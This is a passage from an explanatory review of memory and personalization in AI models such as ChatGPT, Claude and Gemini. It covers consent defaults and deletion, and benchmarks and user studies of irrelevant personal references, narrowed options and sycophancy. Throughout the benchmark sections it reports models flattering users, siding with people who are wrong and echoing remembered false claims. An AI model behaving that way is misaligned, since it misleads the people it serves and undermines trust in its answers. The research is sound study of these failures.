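*OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one, which still fails about one time in six. OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. All three tests use questions for which personal information matters, and OpenAI describes no test of whether ChatGPT leaves out irrelevant personal facts. An assistant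 could do well on the recall test and still annoy someone by mentioning their camera in every conversation.

### The rollout of Personal Intelligence in 2026

Google introduced Personal Intelligence to paying users in the United States and dropped the subscription requirement within about two months:

| Date | Change | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Launch in the Gemini app, as a beta | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra |
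| 22 January | Launch in AI Mode, with Gmail and Google Photos | The same subscribers, in English |
| 17 March | No subscription needed in AI Mode; gradual release to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome | US users with personal accounts |
| 23 November | Google Wallet connection begins to roll out in AI Mode | Users who opt in |

Fortune reported at the January launch that the personal data Google already had gave it an advantage competitors might struggle to match. Fortune also warned that someone who broke into a Google account could access information gathered from several services.

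The Wallet connection extends Personal Intelligence to a person's finances. AI Mode can suggest ways to spend less or get more from credit card rewards. It can read account information but cannot move money, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026).

In the November announcement, Google also promised that connections to Drive and the Gemini app would follow in the coming weeks. Drive would let AI Mode use a person's documents and spreadsheets, for instance to prepare for tax season. The Gemini connection would let someone explore an idea in one product and continue in the other. Google also promised a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers to show what personal context AI Mode had used. The user could then reply with a correction such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian".

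Google also said that AI Mode and AI Overviews would make more use of recent searches, so that someone planning a trip could continue planning it in a new conversation. Newsroom America reported that users would begin to see this change, while *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) described it as coming soon. The change extends the short-term profile that Google appeared to have kept in 2018.

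### Defaults, consent prompts and deletion

The companies ask for permission at different points. Google's connections to personal apps stay off until the user turns them on, but Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*:

| Feature | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence connections to Google apps | Off |
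| Claude's memory on Free, Pro and Max plans | On |
| Claude's memory on current Team and Enterprise plans | Off |
| Claude's memory of sensitive topics | Off |
| Claude's search of past chats, on paid plans | On |
| ChatGPT's improved memory in healthcare and other regulated workspaces | Off |

Sensitive topics in Claude's memory include health, race, religion and politics. If a user allows Claude to save these topics, a notice appears each time it saves one. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

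When Claude first became able to search past chats, an Anthropic spokesperson said it would not build a user profile, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced memory as a "fully optional" feature for workplaces. Less than a year later, memory was on by default for individuals. Google Search made a similar move from opt-in to opt-out between 2004 and 2009.

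An opt-in feature can also come with pressure to accept. In November 2026, Google showed AI Mode users a pop-up that read "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence", with a blue button to continue. Schwartz (2026) called this "a bit extreme" in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*. In the Gemini app, a single tap can connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. This is convenient, but the user then makes one decision about several kinds of data that they might judge differently.

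Turning personalization off does not stop all storage and use of personal data. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google has split the single setting for saved history and personalization into two. Someone who switches off Personalized Recommendations still has a saved search history unless they also pause or delete it. Location, language and device still affect results, and Google says recent searches do too for school accounts. ChatGPT may use limited personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

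Data used in an assistant's answer may also be used for training. Google says Gemini Apps train on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce answers, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. A passage from an email could therefore enter the training data if Gemini retrieved it for an answer. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off the setting that allows it.

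Users can now inspect more of their profiles than they could in 2009. At that time, people who had not signed in to Google could delete their search history but not view it, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results*. Claude's settings list every topic in its memory, and the user can edit or delete each one. ChatGPT offers a summary and may list the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer. OpenAI warns that both the summary and the list may be incomplete.

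Deleting a fact can take several steps. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes a fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. Claude's earlier memory dropped information when the user deleted the chat it came from, but the current version keeps it until the user deletes it separately. Claude also saves topics during a chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the moment at the end when a user might have decided not to keep them.

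Even written guidance can mislead users. Syracuse University advised people who did not want Claude to remember a conversation to delete it afterward, but deletion no longer removes anything Claude has already saved to memory. The university also suggested logging in through the browser's incognito mode, which stops the browser from keeping a history. Claude can still save the conversation to the user's account unless the user opens one of Claude's own incognito chats.

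## Benchmarks: assistants tested with and without a profile

Google listed failures in Personal Intelligence without saying how often they occur, and OpenAI's published tests covered only questions for which personal information matters. Researchers have measured benefits and harms more systematically with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scoring rules.

In the usual design, a model answers the same question several times, and only the information about the user changes. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used four versions: the question alone, with a user profile, with passages retrieved from the user's past conversations, and with both. If answers are consistently worse with the profile than without it, the profile is the likely cause.

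When a question has one right answer, a program can check the response against a key. Advice and long reports have no key, so researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge model, grade them using written instructions. A judge model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores are useful only if they agree with people's judgments.

### Benefits, from headlines to personal questions

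The early benchmarks measured only benefits. LaMP, by Salemi and co-workers, uses reviews, emails, articles and other material that people wrote. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which still relies on LaMP, lists six tasks: identifying a citation, tagging a movie, predicting a product rating, writing a news headline, writing a scholarly title and paraphrasing a tweet. The model receives records of a person's past activity, and the right answer is what that person chose or wrote.

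The writing tasks use ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both. *LongLaMP* (2024) extended the test to longer texts and reports average improvements of 30.21% in ROUGE-1 and 47.5% in ROUGE-L.

These gains are large, but they measure how closely the output resembles the user's own writing. A model that imitates someone's headlines well has learned their style, which is useful for drafting an email in their name. That matters less when the person wants to learn something, because the best answer may look nothing like what they would have written.

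LaMP-QA, a later benchmark for long answers, comes closer to this. According to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), it has 2,830 questions about art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each asker's earlier questions serve as the profile. Askers also wrote a longer explanation of what they wanted, which the model does not see. The benchmark turns this explanation into a list of points that a good answer should cover, and an evaluator scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each point. For example, someone who asks how to take up running might explain that they have bad knees and little free time, and a good answer would address both.

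*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same benchmark and includes a model that answers without any profile, so the comparison isolates what the profile adds. The standard is a real person's stated need, which is better than resemblance. However, the design omits the obvious alternative of having the assistant ask the runner about their knees.

### Personalized research reports

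Research reports are harder to test because a benchmark needs a question, information about the person asking it, and a standard for a good report. *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) describes a dataset that combines users' requests, their private drafts, notes and papers, and reports they wrote. No public collection had all three, so the researchers assembled one by hand. A user's report shows how they write and what they tend to include. But scoring other reports by their similarity to it would give little credit for including an important paper the user had missed.

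*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research assistant, MyScholarQA, and a benchmark for it. MyScholarQA reads papers that a user selects and infers a profile of what the user knows, believes and works on. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions such as "add section on metrics", basing some on the profile and others on the question alone. The user can edit the profile and the actions before the system searches for papers and writes the report.

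The benchmark paired each computer science question with papers by one author, who stood in for a user. Some authors had worked on the subject of the question and others had not. A judge model that could see the profile preferred the personalized actions to generic ones more than 91% of the time. However, between 16% and 28% of the personalized actions contradicted the question, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% of the generic ones. These contradictions often arose when the author's papers had little to do with the question. Long-term topic profiles in the MSN search logs had a similar weakness with new queries.

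MyScholarQA's finished reports covered 91.4% of what a correct answer needed, compared with 88.9% for its unmodified base system, and included citations for 81.4% of claims, compared with 76.9%. But every system in this comparison received the same list of actions along with the question. The scores therefore show that MyScholarQA carried out the actions well, but they are weak evidence on whether a personalized report is better than a generic one.

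Balepur and colleagues then had 21 computer science researchers use the system with their own papers and questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and personalized passages. Their complaints revealed nine common problems that none of the automatic scores had detected. These included profiles that used the wrong technical terms or overstated how widely something applied to the researcher's work, actions that narrowed the question too much, and reports that were too vague.

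The team tested whether judge models could have predicted these complaints. For each output that a user disliked, they included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judge models did significantly better than that. Better instructions or special training might help, but the result is a serious problem for the field. Of 31 personalization papers the team surveyed from a major 2025 language-technology conference, 17 used judge models and only two included studies with real users.

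### Personal details where they do not belong

PRISK, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests for harm in 3,000 cases. Each profile has ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences, taken from Reddit posts or generated by a model. The past conversations are invented and are close in subject to the question, but contain nothing that helps to answer it. The questions do not require personal information either, so a profile has little chance to improve a score, and the results do not show whether profiles do more good than harm overall.

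The researchers tested 13 models and measured three kinds of harm. Irrelevant personalization means bringing in personal details that the question does not call for. Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful to the person. Sycophantic bias means siding with the user when the answer should be neutral or should correct them. Averaged over the models, the scores were as follows, with 100 the best possible:

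| Measure | Question only | With profile | With retrieved memories | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Naming useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues report average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are drops in percentage points, before rounding, from the question alone to the question with both kinds of personal information.

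The fall in the first row is partly due to the test's design. A model without a profile can hardly mention an irrelevant fact about the user, so it scores 100 almost automatically. The judge marks down any unnecessary reference to the profile, even if the answer is otherwise correct. On existing tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 points, so most of these references were intrusive or distracting but didn't make the answer wrong.

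Models differed widely. When given both kinds of personal information, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. A gap this large suggests that how well a model avoids such details depends heavily on how its company trains it.

Deciding when a preference matters is easier for people than for models. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. In their benchmark, RPEval, the model has to decide whether to ignore a preference, use it to support the answer or let it determine the answer. When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time and the four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the models' instructions were to consider whether each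 preference applied.

When several preferences were involved, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while models did so in 2% to 6%. One of the most common errors was restricting an answer to what the person already liked when general suggestions would also have been appropriate. Feng and colleagues call this a "filter bubble" error, which is close to what Google calls tunnel vision. They acknowledge that there is no perfectly objective standard for how much a preference should count, so some of the gap between people and models may reflect disagreement about borderline cases.

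More elaborate memory systems seem to make the problem worse. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models with four kinds of memory and with none. Their 1,700 cases cover irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS differ. A model's overall score was between 26.2% and 61.1% lower with memory than without it.

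GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 83.1 without memory to 56.0 with simple retrieval of past conversations and 40.5 with MemU, which organizes and summarizes what it stores. On entirely unrelated questions like the one about HTTP, the scores were 99.9, 77.6 and 38.0. The memory systems often retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant, and the model tended to use it.

Hu and colleagues measured repetition by giving a model different questions on related subjects and comparing its answers:

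repetition score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

A higher score means more variety. Memory lowered this score too, although some similarity is reasonable when one person asks all the questions. For example, a vegetarian who asks for several dinner ideas should get vegetarian answers every time.

### Options left out

Narrowing is harder to notice than an irrelevant detail because the user sees only the options that remain. Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas. For each request, they pooled the options that models had suggested to any persona, about 20 in all, and marked which would be useful to each persona. They then calculated

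coverage = options named / options in the pool

relative coverage = options named with a profile / options named without one

useful-item recall = useful options named / all options useful to this person

Suppose a pool contains 20 options, all useful to the person. The model lists 12 of them without a profile and 7 with one. Coverage falls from 12/20 = 0.60 to 7/20 = 0.35, and relative coverage is 7/12 = 0.58. Useful-item recall falls by the same amount as coverage because every option is useful.

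A shorter list can still be an improvement if the profile removes suggestions the person could not use. Suppose instead that only 8 of the 20 options suit this person, and the model names 6 of those 8 without the profile and 7 with it. Coverage is the same as before, but recall rises from 6/8 = 0.75 to 7/8 = 0.88.

Recall fell for every model in the benchmark, so profiles led models to drop suitable options too. This is the most informative of the three PRISK results for someone planning a trip or comparing treatments. But recall doesn't account for order or length. A person with 15 suitable options may prefer an answer that lists the best five with reasons, which would have a recall of only 0.33.

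The researchers also measured how much more often a model left out a useful option for one group than for everyone else. If it left out the option for 40% of older personas and 15% of younger ones, the difference would be 25 percentage points. Omission rates varied with gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues report that the omissions amplified social stereotypes.

### Agreement with the user

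PRISK tests sycophancy partly with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Even without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with posters who were clearly at fault, and it did so more often with a profile. Other cases test whether a model abandons a neutral position for one the user prefers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

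A person's conversations with an assistant may contain both a mistake and its correction, and a memory system may keep only the mistake. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with the MIST benchmark. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science or medicine, or a dubious moral principle. In a new conversation, a model answers a multiple-choice question on the same matter. It receives either no history, the whole earlier conversation, or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems extracted from it.

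The measure needs no judge model:

sycophancy = correct answers that switch to the user's wrong option / all answers that were correct without history

If a model gets 90 questions right without history and then switches to the user's choice on 18 of them, its score is 18/90 = 20%. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
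| Whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Giving the assistant the whole conversation did little harm, so seeing the user's opinion was not enough to cause most of the failures. The notes tended to record the user's beliefs and omit the assistant's replies. When the assistant had pushed back instead of supporting the user, sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but barely changed with Mem0. When the user admitted the mistake, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

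The effect on science was small in absolute terms. The moral questions have only two options, and a model may treat a remembered principle as a request to answer according to the user's values. This would still be a failure in MIST, because its dilemmas have widely agreed answers, but it differs from accepting a false medical claim.

Memory also helped when the user was right, correcting 38% to 43% of wrong science answers and 72% to 87% of wrong moral answers. Giving the model the whole conversation worked nearly as well, correcting 40% and 72%, respectively.

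Personal information could increase agreement simply because it makes the prompt longer or the conversation more sociable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these explanations with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Each message came with different combinations of a one-paragraph profile and a conversation of about 32,000 tokens:

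| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user who wrote the message | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| Long conversations with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Matching profile, then the mathematics, science and coding conversation | +2.42 points |
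| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 points |

Agreement increased because the profile matched the person, not because of length alone or the mere presence of a profile. A conversation with personal content also raised agreement, even when it came from someone else, so social context has a smaller effect of its own. A matching profile had the largest effect when it came right before the message and a smaller one when a long conversation came in between.

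The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). On average, how the user wrote had about three times as large an effect as the profile. Without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that showed a lot.

### Memories that a model should ignore

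Ignoring all memories would prevent these failures but make memory useless. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, therefore tested 18 models on three sets of cases. In 200 cases, a memory from one part of life should not affect an answer about another. In 200 more, a remembered belief should not bias the answer. In the last 100, a good answer requires a memory. The failure rates included:

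| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Sycophancy | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all helpful memories and still ignored most irrelevant ones. GPT-4o ignored slightly more irrelevant memories but missed about half of the helpful ones. A benchmark that measured only whether models ignore irrelevant memories would have ranked GPT-4o above Claude Opus 4.5.

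The median of 97.8% comes from cases selected to make models fail, so it does not show how often assistants with memory are sycophantic in ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues found these cases with an automated search, then checked them on other models. They also generated three answers per harmful case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was bad. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of failing, the case would fail with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. The three answers are probably not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the rule always raises the rate.

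The sycophancy cases were selected because models failed on them, so it seems too strong for Pulipaka and colleagues to say that they approximate the risk in actual use. The benchmark is better suited to comparing different models, or the same model with and without memory. When the researchers gave models memories from other cases, failures from irrelevant memories became 2 to 12 times less common, which confirms that the particular memories mattered.

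Different definitions also explain why the 6.97 points in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues are so far below the 61.7 points in PRISK. PRISK's judge compares each answer with a general one and rates any drift toward the user's preference on a scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only unwarranted agreement, so a model is not penalized for supporting a claim that deserves support. Their study is probably the better guide to how much a short profile increases harmful agreement, although its users and messages are synthetic too.

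Judge models appear more reliable here than in the study of research reports. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of examples, and PersistBench's ranking of eight models closely matched a ranking by people. In PRISK, people accepted the judge's work 84% to 90% of the time, but for two of the three measures they saw the judge's score and explanation first, which makes agreement easier. These judges had to recognize an irrelevant detail or an endorsement of a false claim, which is much easier than predicting whether a particular person would be satisfied, as the judges that failed for Balepur and colleagues had to do.

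### Claims that agents write down

Most of these benchmarks supply the memories, but many assistants write their own, so a mistake in one conversation can carry over into later ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two assistants that write their own memories, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one of the 1,600 tasks, a user insists that it is never right to throw things away and promotes a method of keeping and cataloging everything. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method. The agent still tells the client to catalog every item.

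Answers in the second conversation relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% when it had not. Agents that save a claim may also be more inclined to accept it, so this comparison overstates the effect of the note somewhat. Between runs of the same task, the difference was still 28.4 percentage points. In 38.8% of runs, the saved record gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. For example, one note recorded a passing opinion as part of the user's philosophy.

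On this benchmark, the failure rate with Hermes-Agent fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. But averaged over the newest model from each of four companies, the failure rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. Most of the other benchmarks tested GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 or 3 models, so their absolute failure rates may be out of date. The risk remains, though, since remembering that the user distrusted the media still made Claude Opus 5.5 cite a misleading article more often in Hagar's experiment.

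### What the remedies cost

To keep irrelevant memories from reaching the model, Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only those close enough in meaning to the question. A strict threshold eliminated failures from irrelevant memories, but the model then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases. Similarity is a poor test of relevance. A preference for rhythmic music is close in subject to a request for sleep audio, but should not apply to it. A peanut allergy could be essential to planning a weekend in Bangkok, even though the two subjects have little in common.

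Having another language model choose the memories cost less and achieved less. The main results for remedies whose cost researchers measured were:

| Remedy | Benchmark | Effect on harm | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity threshold | PersistBench | Irrelevant memory used: 50% to 0%; sycophancy: 88% to 14% | Failure to use helpful memories: 20% to 97% |
| Another model selects memories | PersistBench | Irrelevant memory used: 50% to 31%; sycophancy almost unchanged | Failure to use helpful memories: 19% to 27% |
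| Model checks or condenses memories before answering | OP-Bench | Scores up to 20.0% better | Recall of past conversations up to 8.5% worse |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | MIST, with Mem0 | Moral sycophancy: 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall accuracy: 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Notes include the assistant's replies | MIST, with Mem0 | Moral sycophancy: 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall accuracy: 73.6% to 75.2% |
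| Summary replaces separate notes | MIST, with Mem0 | Moral sycophancy: 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall accuracy: 73.6% to 75.7% |

The remedies in the last two rows are the most promising because they reduced harm without reducing recall. They preserve the context in which the user said something, including any correction. Neither is ready for a product. The version that included the assistant's replies often recorded those replies as the user's own conflicting opinions, and the summaries had no way to replace outdated information. Bensal and colleagues work at Writer, an AI company, and tested these remedies with only one memory system.

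Asking a model to consider relevance first has produced inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues had models decide, before answering, whether the profile and memories were necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0. Its recall of useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, far below the 71.3 reached without personal information. Its resistance to sycophancy rose from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 without personal information. Apparently, a fact about the user can still influence a model's recommendations after the model stops mentioning it. PRISK contains few questions whose answers a profile should improve, so this test could not show how much useful personalization was lost.

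In RPEval, a simple reminder to judge relevance did not help. On difficult cases from a commercial assistant, it reduced the share in which the model handled every preference correctly from 48.2% to 12.6%. Feng and colleagues developed a more elaborate check, which considers several things the user might mean:

P(meaning | question, memory) ∝ P(question | meaning, memory) × P(meaning | memory)

The first term on the right is the chance that the user would have phrased the question this way if they had a given meaning in mind, and the second is how plausible that meaning is given their preferences. Someone who wanted rhythmic sleep audio would probably have asked for it, so the plain request suggests something calm. The program approximates both terms by ranking the possible meanings, then picks the meaning with the best combined rank.

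This check raised the share of fully correct cases from the commercial assistant to 73.4%. On RPEval, it raised the share from 1.3% to only 24.0% and slightly increased the number of relevant preferences that models ignored. The check also takes extra computation because it generates and compares several interpretations before answering.

An assistant can also be more selective about what it saves. Mao and colleagues gave one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save the user's claims. With Hermes-Agent, the share of runs in which it saved them fell from 22.8% to 14.2%. Later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same rate as when the claim had stayed in the first conversation. Having the user ask twice for the saved note to be corrected or deleted worked about as well, even though three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Having the user take the claim back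 in conversation helped less. The researchers did not measure how many useful facts the instruction kept the agent from saving.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has users compare answers that use the same memories in different ways. A model learns from their choices how a memory should affect an answer, without a fixed rule about when to personalize. This uses the judgment of the people the assistant is supposed to help, but a user may also prefer an answer because it flatters them.

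## Studies of people using personalized assistants

Most benchmarks of personalized assistants rely on invented users, so they cannot show what real people do with the answers. A person might ignore a flattering reply or start asking questions that invite more flattery. Far fewer studies have tested how real people respond.

### One-sided questions

In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched a controversial question and wrote a short essay about it. The topics were universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), and student loan forgiveness. Participants first gave their opinion, then made at least three queries using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Some versions of the chatbot linked to sources, but this made no difference to the results. For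 each topic, every system searched the same 47 documents (18 for, 20 against and 9 neutral).

The researchers labeled each query by the side it favored and calculated

one-sidedness = (queries favoring the person's side − queries favoring the other side) / all queries

Someone who supports funding sanctuary cities and asks three questions about the benefits and two about the drawbacks scores (3 − 2)/5 = 20%.

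In a second experiment, another 148 people used a chatbot that leaned toward or against the opinion they had just given. It searched only neutral documents and those on its assigned side, and its instructions told it to favor that side. The researchers compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment:

| | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the person's side | Chatbot on the other side |
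|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 75 | 73 | 75 |
| One-sidedness of queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift further toward the person's side, on a 6-point scale | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

People asked more one-sided questions of a neutral chatbot than of a search engine. But they made only about three and a half queries each, so 15.6% amounts to roughly half a query more for their own side than for the other. Their essays were no more one-sided, and their opinions did not shift. The search engine's users also opened more articles on their own side, an average of 4.5 compared with 3.3 on the other. The query score doesn't count the articles opened, so it probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of search. One result did point to polarization. After the search, participants rated how far they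 agreed with two new articles, one on each side, and the gap between the ratings was 0.8 points for the search engine's users and 1.8 for the chatbot's.

The chatbot on the person's side had a much larger effect on queries. The shift in opinion was small, and its difference from the shift with the neutral chatbot fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Participants recognized the bias of a chatbot that leaned against them, but they did not rate the one on their side as significantly more biased than the neutral one. This supports the filter bubble argument's claim that people do not notice bias toward their own views.

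The agreeing chatbot in effect had a user profile containing a single opinion. But Sharma and colleagues removed the opposing documents and told it to take sides. Ordinary assistants with memory are not set up this way, so the results are closer to a worst case. The study also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates current models and ChatGPT's memory.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined one-sided searching further in 21 studies with 9,906 people, but did not repeat the comparison between chatbots and search engines. They first asked people for their beliefs on six topics and the search terms they would use. Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus, and the lean correlated weakly with the person's beliefs (0.13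 to 0.24). When people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, but only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned phrases, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations depending on the topic. On one topic, people who believed they had different search terms but saw identical results did not differ in their beliefs, so the results rather than the wording had changed people's minds. Answers from ChatGPT-3.5 had a similar effect, about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though they mentioned the opposing view. Asking people to consider how narrow their searches were helped little, while showing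 them broader results changed their beliefs more.

None of this required a profile, as with the partisan gap in Google results. Newer systems have a similar weakness. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that run their own searches, using balanced sets of documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer before the search, accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely between models. The suggestion changed which sources some models found or opened, and what others concluded after reading. A correct suggestion generally improved accuracy.

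### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students asked it whatever they would normally ask a language model, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then used these histories to test assistants for two kinds of sycophancy: agreement, which means telling users that they did nothing wrong, and mirroring, which means presenting a subject from the user's point of view. A model can mirror users without endorsing anything they have said.

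To measure agreement, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model gave advice on these cases with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the same history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user was at fault:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
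|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

In three of the five models, the summary did far more harm than the conversations it came from. The MIST benchmark showed a similar pattern with commercial memory systems. In the five-model study, however, the summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the conversations did not, which may explain much of the difference. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable because the researchers excluded the 38% of conversation histories for which the model produced nonsense.

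Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 5 to 15 points in three models, so part of the effect of a long history may have little to do with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that unrelated technical conversations slightly reduced agreement. The effect probably depends on the models and on what the conversations are about.

Mirroring, unlike flattery, depended on how well the model could infer the student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, from 1 to 4. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But the models also guessed each student's politics, and the students rated the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2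 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with an increase in the match rating of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The students supplied the histories and judged the political explanations, but they never received the advice. A judge model graded the advice instead, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. The study therefore shows that real histories can change a model's advice, but it did not test whether the students would have believed that advice.

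In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) separate warmth from agreement in another way. They gave nine models random invented personas and had a judge model compare each personalized answer with a generic one. If the persona made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized answer half the time. On personal advice questions, it rated the personalized answer as more emotionally validating 65.8% of the time, but as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 26.8% of the time, so the personalized answers were usually kinder but also more willing to question the user. In debates, the judge rated the personalized answer as more open to the user's opinion 70.4% of the time.

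They also tested personas on posts from the same Reddit forum and found no consistent effect on whether models blamed the poster. This seems to conflict with the large increases that Jain and colleagues found. But these personas were short lists of traits such as age and personality, the models weren't told to use them, and most of the models were different from those in Jain and colleagues' study. How a system supplies personal information, and what it tells the model to do with it, may matter more than whether it has any.

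### Trials of benefit

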